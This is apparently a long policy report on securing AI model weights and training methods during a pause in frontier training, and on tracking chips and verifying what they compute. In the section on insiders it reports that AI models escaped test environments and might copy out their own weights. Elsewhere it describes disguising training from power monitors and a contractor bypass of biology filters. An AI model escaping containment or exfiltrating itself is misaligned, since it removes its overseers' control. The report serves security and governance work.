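A lab has to start by finding every copy of a model's weights, because a thief needs only the least protected one. These may include training checkpoints, research copies and copies that serve customers. Anthropic offers Claude Opus 4.6 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own service, so the security of the model's weights depends on several companies. A pause would let a lab retire many research copies. Evaluators might still need old checkpoints to reconstruct how much compute went into a model, so the lab would do better to move those to offline storage than to delete them.

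The remaining copies should be kept in restricted clusters. Anthropic now requires highly restricted computing environments for training and running its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). During its security push in the spring, Anthropic also set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so a program there can contact the outside world only if someone has allowed it to. An intruder who gets in still has to find a way to send the weights out.

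Two-person approval makes it harder for a single employee, or a hacker with one employee's password, to take the weights. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve each request for access to weights. The company introduced this rule, along with limits on outgoing data, as part of the measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Staff with privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires. Two-person approval works only if the second person checks each request, and someone who receives dozens a day may stop reading them.

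Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing moves that step inside the chip. Before the lab's key server releases the key, the chip sends a signed statement that it is genuine and is running approved code. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read and encrypts anything it sends out, so even an administrator with full control of the server sees only encrypted data.

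RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this technique as a next step, but considered it unready in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation still depends partly on the server's main processor, and chip makers don't promise that their hardware will withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also be able to get data out by combining several individually approved operations.

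### Limits on outgoing data

If every other defence fails, a lab can still make the weights slow to remove. The calculation is simple:

time = size of the weights ÷ rate of transfer

A one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to leave a cluster over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. If hardware at the edge of the cluster limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same file takes 11.6 days, which gives security staff more than a week to notice the transfer.

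During a pause, even a very slow theft of model weights can be worthwhile, because the weights do not become obsolete. At one megabyte a second, an undetected thief could take 31 terabytes in a year. To keep even one terabyte from leaving within a year, outgoing data would have to be limited to about 32 kilobytes a second. Text takes roughly four bytes per token, so this limit would allow about 8,000 tokens a second, the output of some 100 agents that each write 80 tokens a second. The limit would have to be lower if the thief compressed the weights.

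A model that serves the public produces far more text than that. If a lab's customers receive a trillion tokens a day, the answers come to four terabytes, so a limit loose enough for them would let a terabyte out every six hours. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use without stopping theft. The limits work best for models that only a lab's own staff use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of the data inside the protected cluster, for example by deleting a model's reasoning before its answer leaves.

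### Insiders, contractors and agents

An insider already has permission to pass many of these barriers. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. A pause might give insiders more reasons to leak. A researcher who thinks the pause is a mistake could take the weights to someone who will continue development, and one who distrusts the big labs could publish them.

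Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting. The top tiers would require interviews with the employee and their references. Only people in the highest tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. A private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough for SL5.

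Vetting also has to cover other companies' workers. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at firms that label its data had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took the weights. Because the contractors could use the model but not copy it, Anthropic could end their access by closing the route, which it did on the day it found out.

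AI agents are a newer kind of insider. Over the summer, investigators found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Such a model might try to copy its own weights out. Many defences against spies would also stop this, but the draft SL5 standard does not yet include measures designed for misaligned models.

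### What SL5 would cost

Thiergart and colleagues want to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. Under their design, the weights would stay in sealed enclaves, each within one building, where only tested and signed code could run. Enclaves could not connect directly to each other over a network, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. No one could bring in phones or other wireless devices, and shielding would block stray signals that might reveal what the machines were doing.

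Firm estimates of the total cost are hard to find, but Anthropic's much smaller effort in the spring gives some idea of the labour cost. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, the 150 or so product engineers it reassigned would cost about $19 million for three months. That figure leaves out the researchers who also moved and the features that product teams put off, and the effort did not bring the company to SL4. SL5 would also need new buildings, guards, specialised chips and permanent vetting staff. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't deliver it. A lab would pay the whole cost of the security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

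More money cannot speed up the work much, because shielded buildings and new chip designs take years. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If a pause began in early 2027, a determined state could probably get through the defences around the frozen models.

The loss of research speed might matter less during a pause. Rules against linking enclaves could prevent a lab from spreading a training run over several sites, but a lab that has stopped large runs loses little from that. Tighter security would do more to slow safety research, including some of the work that supporters of a pause most want to speed up. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need direct access to its weights, so they would have to work inside the enclave and wait for approval of their code.

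### Losing the training methods

A terabyte of weights takes time to move, but an employee can explain an important training method in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to such methods and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. The experts consulted for the paper thought even weak attackers could exploit people, through anything from deliberate recruitment to careless talk at a conference.

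Leaked training methods could weaken a compute cap by letting a violator do more with the same chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Methods two years ahead of a violator's own would mean three halvings, so the same result would take an eighth of the compute. Sixteen unregistered chips would need five years for a training run at MIRI's proposed limit, but with the leaked methods they could match its result in under eight months. This estimate assumes that progress continued at the historical rate and that the methods work on small clusters.

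The best-documented theft of this kind was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In 2022 and 2023, while secretly involved with two technology companies in China, he copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Google discovered the main uploads about a year and a half after they began. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Ding took documents, not model weights, and they would have been too small to trigger a limit designed to stop transfers of terabytes.

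Other cases are smaller or less certain. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an intruder had read OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology on an internal forum in 2023. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material before a planned move to OpenAI. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reports that outsiders learned about Anthropic's Mythos from internal documents that leaked in March 2026. The documents described the model and its risks but did not enable readers to run it.

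The main defence for training methods is compartmentalisation, in which each researcher sees only what the job requires and few people know a whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs could start on the first three levels now. Protection against leading states would require isolated offices and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would disrupt daily work more than guarding a file of weights does. Researchers also make progress by comparing results, so a lab that separates them too strictly may lose useful ideas.

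Training methods can also leak when customers ask a capable model how to train another one. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic restricts Claude Fable 5's help with pretraining systems, large training clusters and AI chip design.

### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a company opens many accounts with a lab, collects its model's answers to a large set of questions and trains its own model on them. Sealing the cluster or limiting outgoing data does not prevent this, because the lab sends the answers willingly. American labs say Chinese competitors do this on an industrial scale. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

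DeepSeek has disputed part of this. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it said it had not deliberately trained the model on answers from OpenAI's models, though its web data contained some. An American lab can count suspicious accounts but cannot see what a competitor did with the answers. Even if the accusations are accurate, they do not show how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from copying. DeepSeek has also published methods of its own that other researchers have reused.

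Anthropic argued in July 2026 that distillation lets Chinese labs partly evade chip limits and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument. If Anthropic is right, distillation would threaten American labs less in a long pause than in a race, because Chinese labs that caught up would have no stronger model to copy.

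Labs try to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, a smaller model also rewrites much of the text between an agent's actions. Anthropic tested this by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models gained clearly less skill at coding and cyberattacks, but results for biology were mixed, and the company called the defences "not yet highly robust", ai.rud.is reports. Stricter identity checks would also help, though they would somewhat inconvenience honest customers.

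### Secrecy and outside checks

Evaluators checking whether a lab has stopped mostly need its job logs and chip records, not access to its weights. This matters if a lab allows only 30 people near the weights, because six evaluators would take up a fifth of the list. They can test the model itself through an interface that lets them send it questions but not copy it. RAND recommends the same kind of interface for a lab's own researchers. Anthropic evidently thinks it can protect its weights and still give evaluators access, since Amodei announced the delay to improve weight security in the same essay in which he described that access.

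Letting inspectors check research without showing them training methods is harder. Under MIRI's draft, Chinese and American inspectors would examine the code of larger runs, and each side would fear that the other's inspectors were there to learn its methods. The lab could make them read the code in a closed room and leave with only a verdict, but they would still remember any good ideas they saw. Automated review would reduce that risk if both governments trusted the reviewing software.

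Compartmentalisation would also mean fewer people could report a secret training run. A lab could offset some of this by giving evaluators the full list of projects, even if most employees saw only their own.

### After a leak

A lab that discovers a theft can cancel credentials and disconnect the affected cluster within minutes, which may protect any data not yet copied out. It then has to report the theft, even though the news may embarrass it and lower its share price. The legal framework Anthropic (2026) proposed in June treats any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, while California's law does so only if the theft leads to death or injury. A pause would need the wider definition, because other parties have to know about a stolen model before anyone uses it.

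The right response depends on who has the weights. A criminal group could run the model immediately but might have few chips to improve it. With 16 chips, it would need about six months to reach MIRI's post-training limit. Governments could use that time to look for the group and its chips, while labs used their own models to find and fix software flaws that the stolen model might exploit. If the group published the weights, websites could remove many copies but probably not all of them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

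A state that stole the weights could already have enough chips to train them further. Its rivals would want to resume their own training, even if they could not prove that the state had started. An agreement could give them smaller steps to take first, such as demanding inspections or allowing a stronger model for defensive work only. If the parties had not settled those steps in advance, they would have to negotiate them while suspecting each other of breaking the pause.

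Training methods are even harder to contain than model weights, because the people who learned them can pass them on. Governments could respond to a leak by lowering the compute cap. If a leaked method halved the compute needed for a given ability, they would have to halve the cap to keep that ability out of reach.

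## Tracking chips and checking what they compute

Lowering a compute cap after a leak does little unless governments know where the chips are and what they are computing. Chips are still the easiest part of AI development to control. Unlike weights or training methods, they cannot be copied. Only a few companies can make them, and a large cluster is hard to hide.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI chips, most of which are graphics processors (GPUs), into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site, find existing undeclared chips, and keep the chips at monitored sites from doing forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier proposals, which concentrated on the monitored sites, but they argue that undeclared chips are the most likely to defeat an agreement.

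### From the factory to the data centre

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make almost all advanced processors, and it also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could therefore track new chips by watching a few dozen plants, and could stop production if the tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

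| Stage | What inspectors or governments could do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Register each machine and license its sale | Machines sold before the register began |
| Chip factory | Count output, check who ordered it, halt production | Customers that hide their real owner |
| Packaging and testing | Give each chip an identity and enter it in the register | Working chips written off as faulty |
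| Sale and shipping | Check the buyer and record every transfer | Resale through other countries |
| Data centre | Count the chips, watch them, cut the power | Chips that never arrive or quietly leave |
| Retirement | Confirm that the chip has been destroyed | Old chips sold on without a record |

Some of these weak points are already known. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through purchases by universities and shipments via Southeast Asia.

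Smuggling on this scale shows that sales rules alone don't keep chips from prohibited buyers. It is weaker evidence that a chip register would fail, because the smugglers did not have to evade one. Once an American exporter has sold a chip, nobody is routinely required to show where it is. China's government also has no reason to help enforce American export controls. If it joined a pause, it would have to account for its own chips, and a missing chip would cast doubt on its compliance.

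### Proving where a chip is

A register is only as good as its last update, so several proposals would have the chips confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a random message. The chip signs it with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

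Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 600 km away and cannot be in China. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. Timing replies to several servers narrows the chip's location to a rough region, which is all the operator has to reveal.

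This location check works only if the chip's private key stays secret. Anyone who extracted the key could move the chip and leave another device at the approved location to answer for it. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that existing chips probably could not protect their keys from a capable state. They suggest putting a small secure processor beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that developing this would take one or two years, and fitting it to existing chips about another year. Inspectors would have to find those chips first.

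*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends using signals to check where chips are and inspecting them in person when a signal looks wrong. It describes the cost as manageable but not trivial. The report expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than stop smuggling, and warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a single organisation keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent body run the servers used for the checks.

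In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

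The bill is the Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November as part of its annual defence bill. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It also lets the government choose among several methods, and describes one of them, on-site audits, only as "periodic". An operator who knows the date of an audit can move chips back in time for it, so audits have to come at random or at very short notice. A larger gap for a pause is that the bill covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not apply to the American data centres that train most frontier models.

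### Counting chips on site

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Operators declare their sites, and inspectors visit, read serial numbers and compare them with the register. Inspectors learn how many chips a company has and what kind they are. The company may consider this sensitive, but inspectors don't need to see any code.

Inspectors can check a sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are gone. If inspectors look for 300 chips picked at random from the register, the chance that at least one is missing is

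1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 16 chips are missing, about as many as MIRI's draft would let someone keep unregistered, inspectors would have to look for roughly 17,000 chips to be equally sure. Sampling catches large diversions with few checks but is poor at catching small ones. Scher and Thiergart would therefore add cameras pointed at the chips and jointly watched exits, which have a precedent in the START nuclear treaty. They would also move AI chips into fewer buildings, though companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

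### Sites that nobody declared

About 20.2 million frontier AI chips existed when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but the large facilities it had located held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

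Investigators can also look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten rate the main methods by the size of site each can find, assuming nobody is trying to hide it.

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works, because large cooling equipment stands out on a small building | Fails, because the cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's | Fails, because the site fits in a 12-metre container | No cooperation |
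| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works partly, with sharper pictures of the same exterior | Fails | Access to the airspace |
| Electricity records | Works partly, since some factories and cryptocurrency mines draw as much | Weak, since large hospitals and cold stores draw as much | Fails, since millions of customers draw as much | Help from the power company |

The limit is therefore around 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this estimate rests largely on one open analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The limit could also be too optimistic, because a site with chips newer than the H100 would need less electricity and cooling for the same computing power. They also think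 a government could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Satellites can reliably detect clusters of 10,000 chips, but whether that is enough depends on the compute cap. At 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day, a hidden cluster of that size would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁵ in 29 days. It would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in two of the eight proposals. Satellites can therefore help a lot with enforcing a loose cap but very little with a strict one. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would depend on chip records, informants and intelligence to find a cluster of 100 chips, a hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably detect.

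If every new chip is registered, the search is at least finite, because inspectors only have to find the chips that existed when the pause began, and some of those will break down. The number of chips that stay hidden matters more the longer a pause lasts.

### Checking what declared chips compute

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they have to tell whether it is doing permitted work or forbidden training. This is hard because both consist of the same basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars, so a check that makes cheating 20% more expensive is useless. They aim to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Methods that fall short of this may still help in combination.

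| Method | Can inspectors use it today? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the site off | Yes | Nothing about the work |
| Reading the code | Yes | Nearly everything |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Not yet, because it needs a computing site that both sides trust | Code, data and weights, but only inside the trusted site |
| Limiting the links between chips | Probably, with existing equipment | How the chips are connected |
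| Recording network traffic | No, it is still a design | Potentially a great deal, unless the records stay sealed |
| Measuring power from outside | Only in tests on single chips | The kind of work, and possibly details of the model |
| Security features in the chip | Not at the strength a treaty needs | Only the answer to an agreed question, if the chip is secure |

The two methods that work best today are the crudest, and one of them reveals the most information. Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can substitute for technology. Governments that badly wanted a pause could start with inspectors who read code and replace them with less intrusive methods as those became ready.

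#### Accounting for chip time

Most of the other methods contribute to what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a stricter form of the bookkeeping that embedded evaluators would do. The operator has to show that the chip time left unverified by inspectors is too little for a forbidden run.

A site with 10,000 chips provides 300,000 chip-days in a month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, so inspectors would have to verify more than 90% of the site's chip time to rule out such a run that month. With 100,000 chips, they would have to verify more than 99%. A lab could also spread a run across the unverified time of several months, since it can stop training and resume from a checkpoint. Even an honest lab's log may understate the computation used. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run logged at 10²⁵ FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵,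 and an inspector cannot easily tell repeated work from hidden work.

Inspectors can check a training log by repeating small parts of the run. The operator saves the weights at regular points, along with the data and settings used between them. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random, load the weights from the start of each, repeat the training and compare the result with the next saved weights. If 10% of the intervals are logged falsely, repeating 29 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors would do this work at a trusted site and report only whether the log was accurate.

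Repeating a training run does not give exactly the same result, because chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, calls exact repetition difficult to deploy for this reason. Inspectors would have to accept a near match, and the two sides would have to agree on how close it must be. The trusted site is a bigger obstacle, because it would hold the most valuable secrets of both countries' labs, and each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it.

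#### Limiting the links between chips

Chips training a large model must communicate constantly, because after each step they have to combine the changes they have calculated for all the weights. But a small group of chips can run a finished model on its own, sending out only text when it answers questions. Scher and Thiergart would therefore divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods.

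For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes for each change, one exchange comes to 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries one megabyte a second, it takes

200,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

A run with 10,000 such exchanges would take 63 years. The same link could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second to customers.

A single pod could still train a model. If a cluster of 12,800 chips can finish a run in a month, one pod of 128 chips needs more than eight years, the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want. But the pod could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a cap as strict as MIRI's would need smaller pods or further checks.

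They consider this one of the most promising methods if a pause comes soon. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. The drawbacks are that images and video need faster links than text does, and that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Each such advance would force inspectors to tighten the limit, which would somewhat impair permitted services.

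Inspectors could also record what passes through the links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records all traffic into and out of a cluster for later checks. It is designed for countries that have no processor they both trust. The device is only a schematic so far, and it would confirm that a log is complete but not that the logged work is allowed.

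#### Measuring power from outside

The electric current a chip draws changes with the work it does. A sensor clamped around the supply cable can measure these changes without relying on the operator's software, which is useful because an operator can forge the chip's own readings. The method has improved quickly since 2024, when Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be easy to fool unless inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

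Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of one Nvidia chip as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. From five seconds of current, their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable mainly because each step ends with an update of the weights, which causes a distinctive dip in the current. Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. Once trained on other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest between 48% and 88% of the time, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises made training take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. This is far less than a 100-fold slowdown, so the method protects a pause only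 if it reliably detects disguised training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from a recording what the declared work looks like in a particular chip's supply current, then raises an alarm at anything else. Because the monitor doesn't need to recognise training, inspectors don't have to foresee every way of disguising it. In the test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. If the operator corrupts the original recording, however, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would need control of the chip while they made the recording. They could later run some known training to check that the alarm still worked, though this exposes only some of the failures.

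Both tests used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a very small model. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms on many neighbouring chips at once, which a large training run should produce. The sensors may also reveal too much about a lab's models. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar measurements to work out a model's structure and even its weights, so a lab would want a say in how finely the sensors measured and who kept the recordings.

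#### Controls built into the chip

Confidential computing, which labs can also use to protect weights, could let a secure chip report on its own work. A lab could then, in principle, prove a fact about a training run without handing over its data or weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this still needs research before regulators could rely on it, mainly because the protection did not yet cover work spread over many chips. *OVIG* adds that AI work on such hardware can still face security risks, and calls the protection "important but incomplete".

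Besides reporting the chip's location, the secure processor that Scher and Thiergart would place beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with the operator's log, or restrict which other chips it exchanges data with. It could also enforce a licence that runs out after a set amount of computation, so that the chip stops unless a regulator renews the licence. Scher and Thiergart expected a version of this to take two to five years.

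Trust is as much of a problem as engineering. Whoever controls the licences can shut down another country's AI services, and each side would suspect the other of having built in a secret way to cause or avoid a shutdown. A pause can begin before this is solved, because as long as the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors can have the power cut and check that it stays off. Built-in controls would mainly let more permitted work continue with fewer people watching it.

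### Old chips and scattered training

Most of the chips in use today were made without strong security features, but link limits, power sensors and cameras work on AI chips of any age once they are in a monitored building. Older AI chips are also harder to hide in useful numbers. Nvidia's A100 does about a third as much work as its successor, the H100, and uses more than half as much power, so a secret cluster of A100s would need more electricity and cooling than an equally capable cluster of H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but acknowledge that low-communication training could eventually make such hardware useful to a violator.

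Training spread over many places is a more serious problem. The 10,000-chip limit assumes that a violator needs one large site. If ten sites of 1,000 chips can work together, satellites may miss all of them. Scher and Thiergart expect this, so they would track chips rather than search for buildings, and monitor even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips.

Scattering chips across sites also creates difficulties for the violator. Every extra site needs staff, equipment and a power contract, which adds people who might talk. The links between sites are slow, and their traffic can reveal the project. But these difficulties may not make training take 100 times as long. Enforcement therefore has to rely mainly on the register, because a violator cannot use ten secret sites without chips to fill them.

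### The compute pause button

A year before *How to Catch a GPU*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combined many of the same tools into a plan for a "Compute Pause Button". It has three parts, which they compare to the legs of a tripod:

- Technical controls would limit what the hardware can do, for example through licences that expire or fixed groups of chips that cannot join others.
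- Traceability would follow chips, key components and large customers through a global register.
- Regulation would set export rules and limit how many chips companies may produce.

They compare the whole scheme to a tax system, which needs rules, a way to collect the tax and audits. They also admit that some parts aren't ready, especially the hardware changes.

The plan's production limits are its most distinctive feature, and they would work well because there are so few factories. Its main omission is a way to find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap's later paper with Barten compares eight proposals, and the pause button is among those with no such method listed. It does not include satellites, electricity records or protection for whistleblowers. It could cut off a violator's supply of new chips, but might not detect a violator who already had enough. *How to Catch a GPU* fills that gap and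 covers the size at which each method fails, but it does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after someone finds a violation.

### What governments already control

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule brings remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

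*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the rule. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company that has its headquarters or parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide this computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

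"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among them. Even so, 760 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days. The rule can hold back a company that wants to train a frontier model, but BIS did not design it to enforce a cap as low as MIRI's.

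It had an effect within days. Moonshot, the Beijing lab that makes the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which had not happened when they spoke.

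Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, was already late with its next flagship model, partly because American labs had made distillation harder. The new rule could push the model into 2027, so the causes of the delay are hard to separate. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights that it says performs as well as models about three or four times as large. If that is right, a shortage of chips slowed the company but also gave it a reason to get more out of each one.

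A pause could build on these controls, because cloud companies now have a legal reason to find out who their large customers are and how much computing each one uses. A register would need the same information. But the rule restricts who may use the chips, not what they compute, and American labs can still train models of any size. It also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips, in factories where American law can't require inspections.

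## Domestic law that could order and enforce a pause

As of early December 2026, no American law clearly gives an official the power to stop a lab's training run. The European Commission can keep a finished model off the European market but has little authority over training elsewhere. China's government could probably stop one of its labs within days, though it would rely on its general power over companies more than on its AI rules.

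| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety plan, reports on risks and incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
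| US export controls | Anyone who exports listed chips, software or technology | A licence | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Only by cutting off a foreign lab's supplies |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Property and deals in which foreigners have an interest | Obedience to the president's orders | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Doubtful for an American lab |
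| Defense Production Act | American industry | Priority for defence orders, and information on request | One year in prison and $10,000 | Doubtful |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ FLOP | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |
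| China's rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public in China | A security assessment and registration | Depends on other laws | No, but the government has other means |

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. It also protects some whistleblowers. Developers don't need anyone's approval to start training. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, because it thought at the time that the risks were too poorly understood for more than transparency rules. By June 2026, it wanted binding rules.

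SB 53 could still give a voluntary pause some legal force. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. If Anthropic had written the January start date for its next model into its plan, starting in December would have been a violation. But a company can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also tiny for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

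New York's legislature first passed a stronger version in June 2025, which barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's. Even the original ban applied only to release, so a lab could have kept training the model and using it internally.

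A state could try to forbid large training runs on its own territory, but labs could then use data centres in other states. California could instead regulate the companies headquartered there. That would invite lawsuits over how far one state may control business in the rest of the country.

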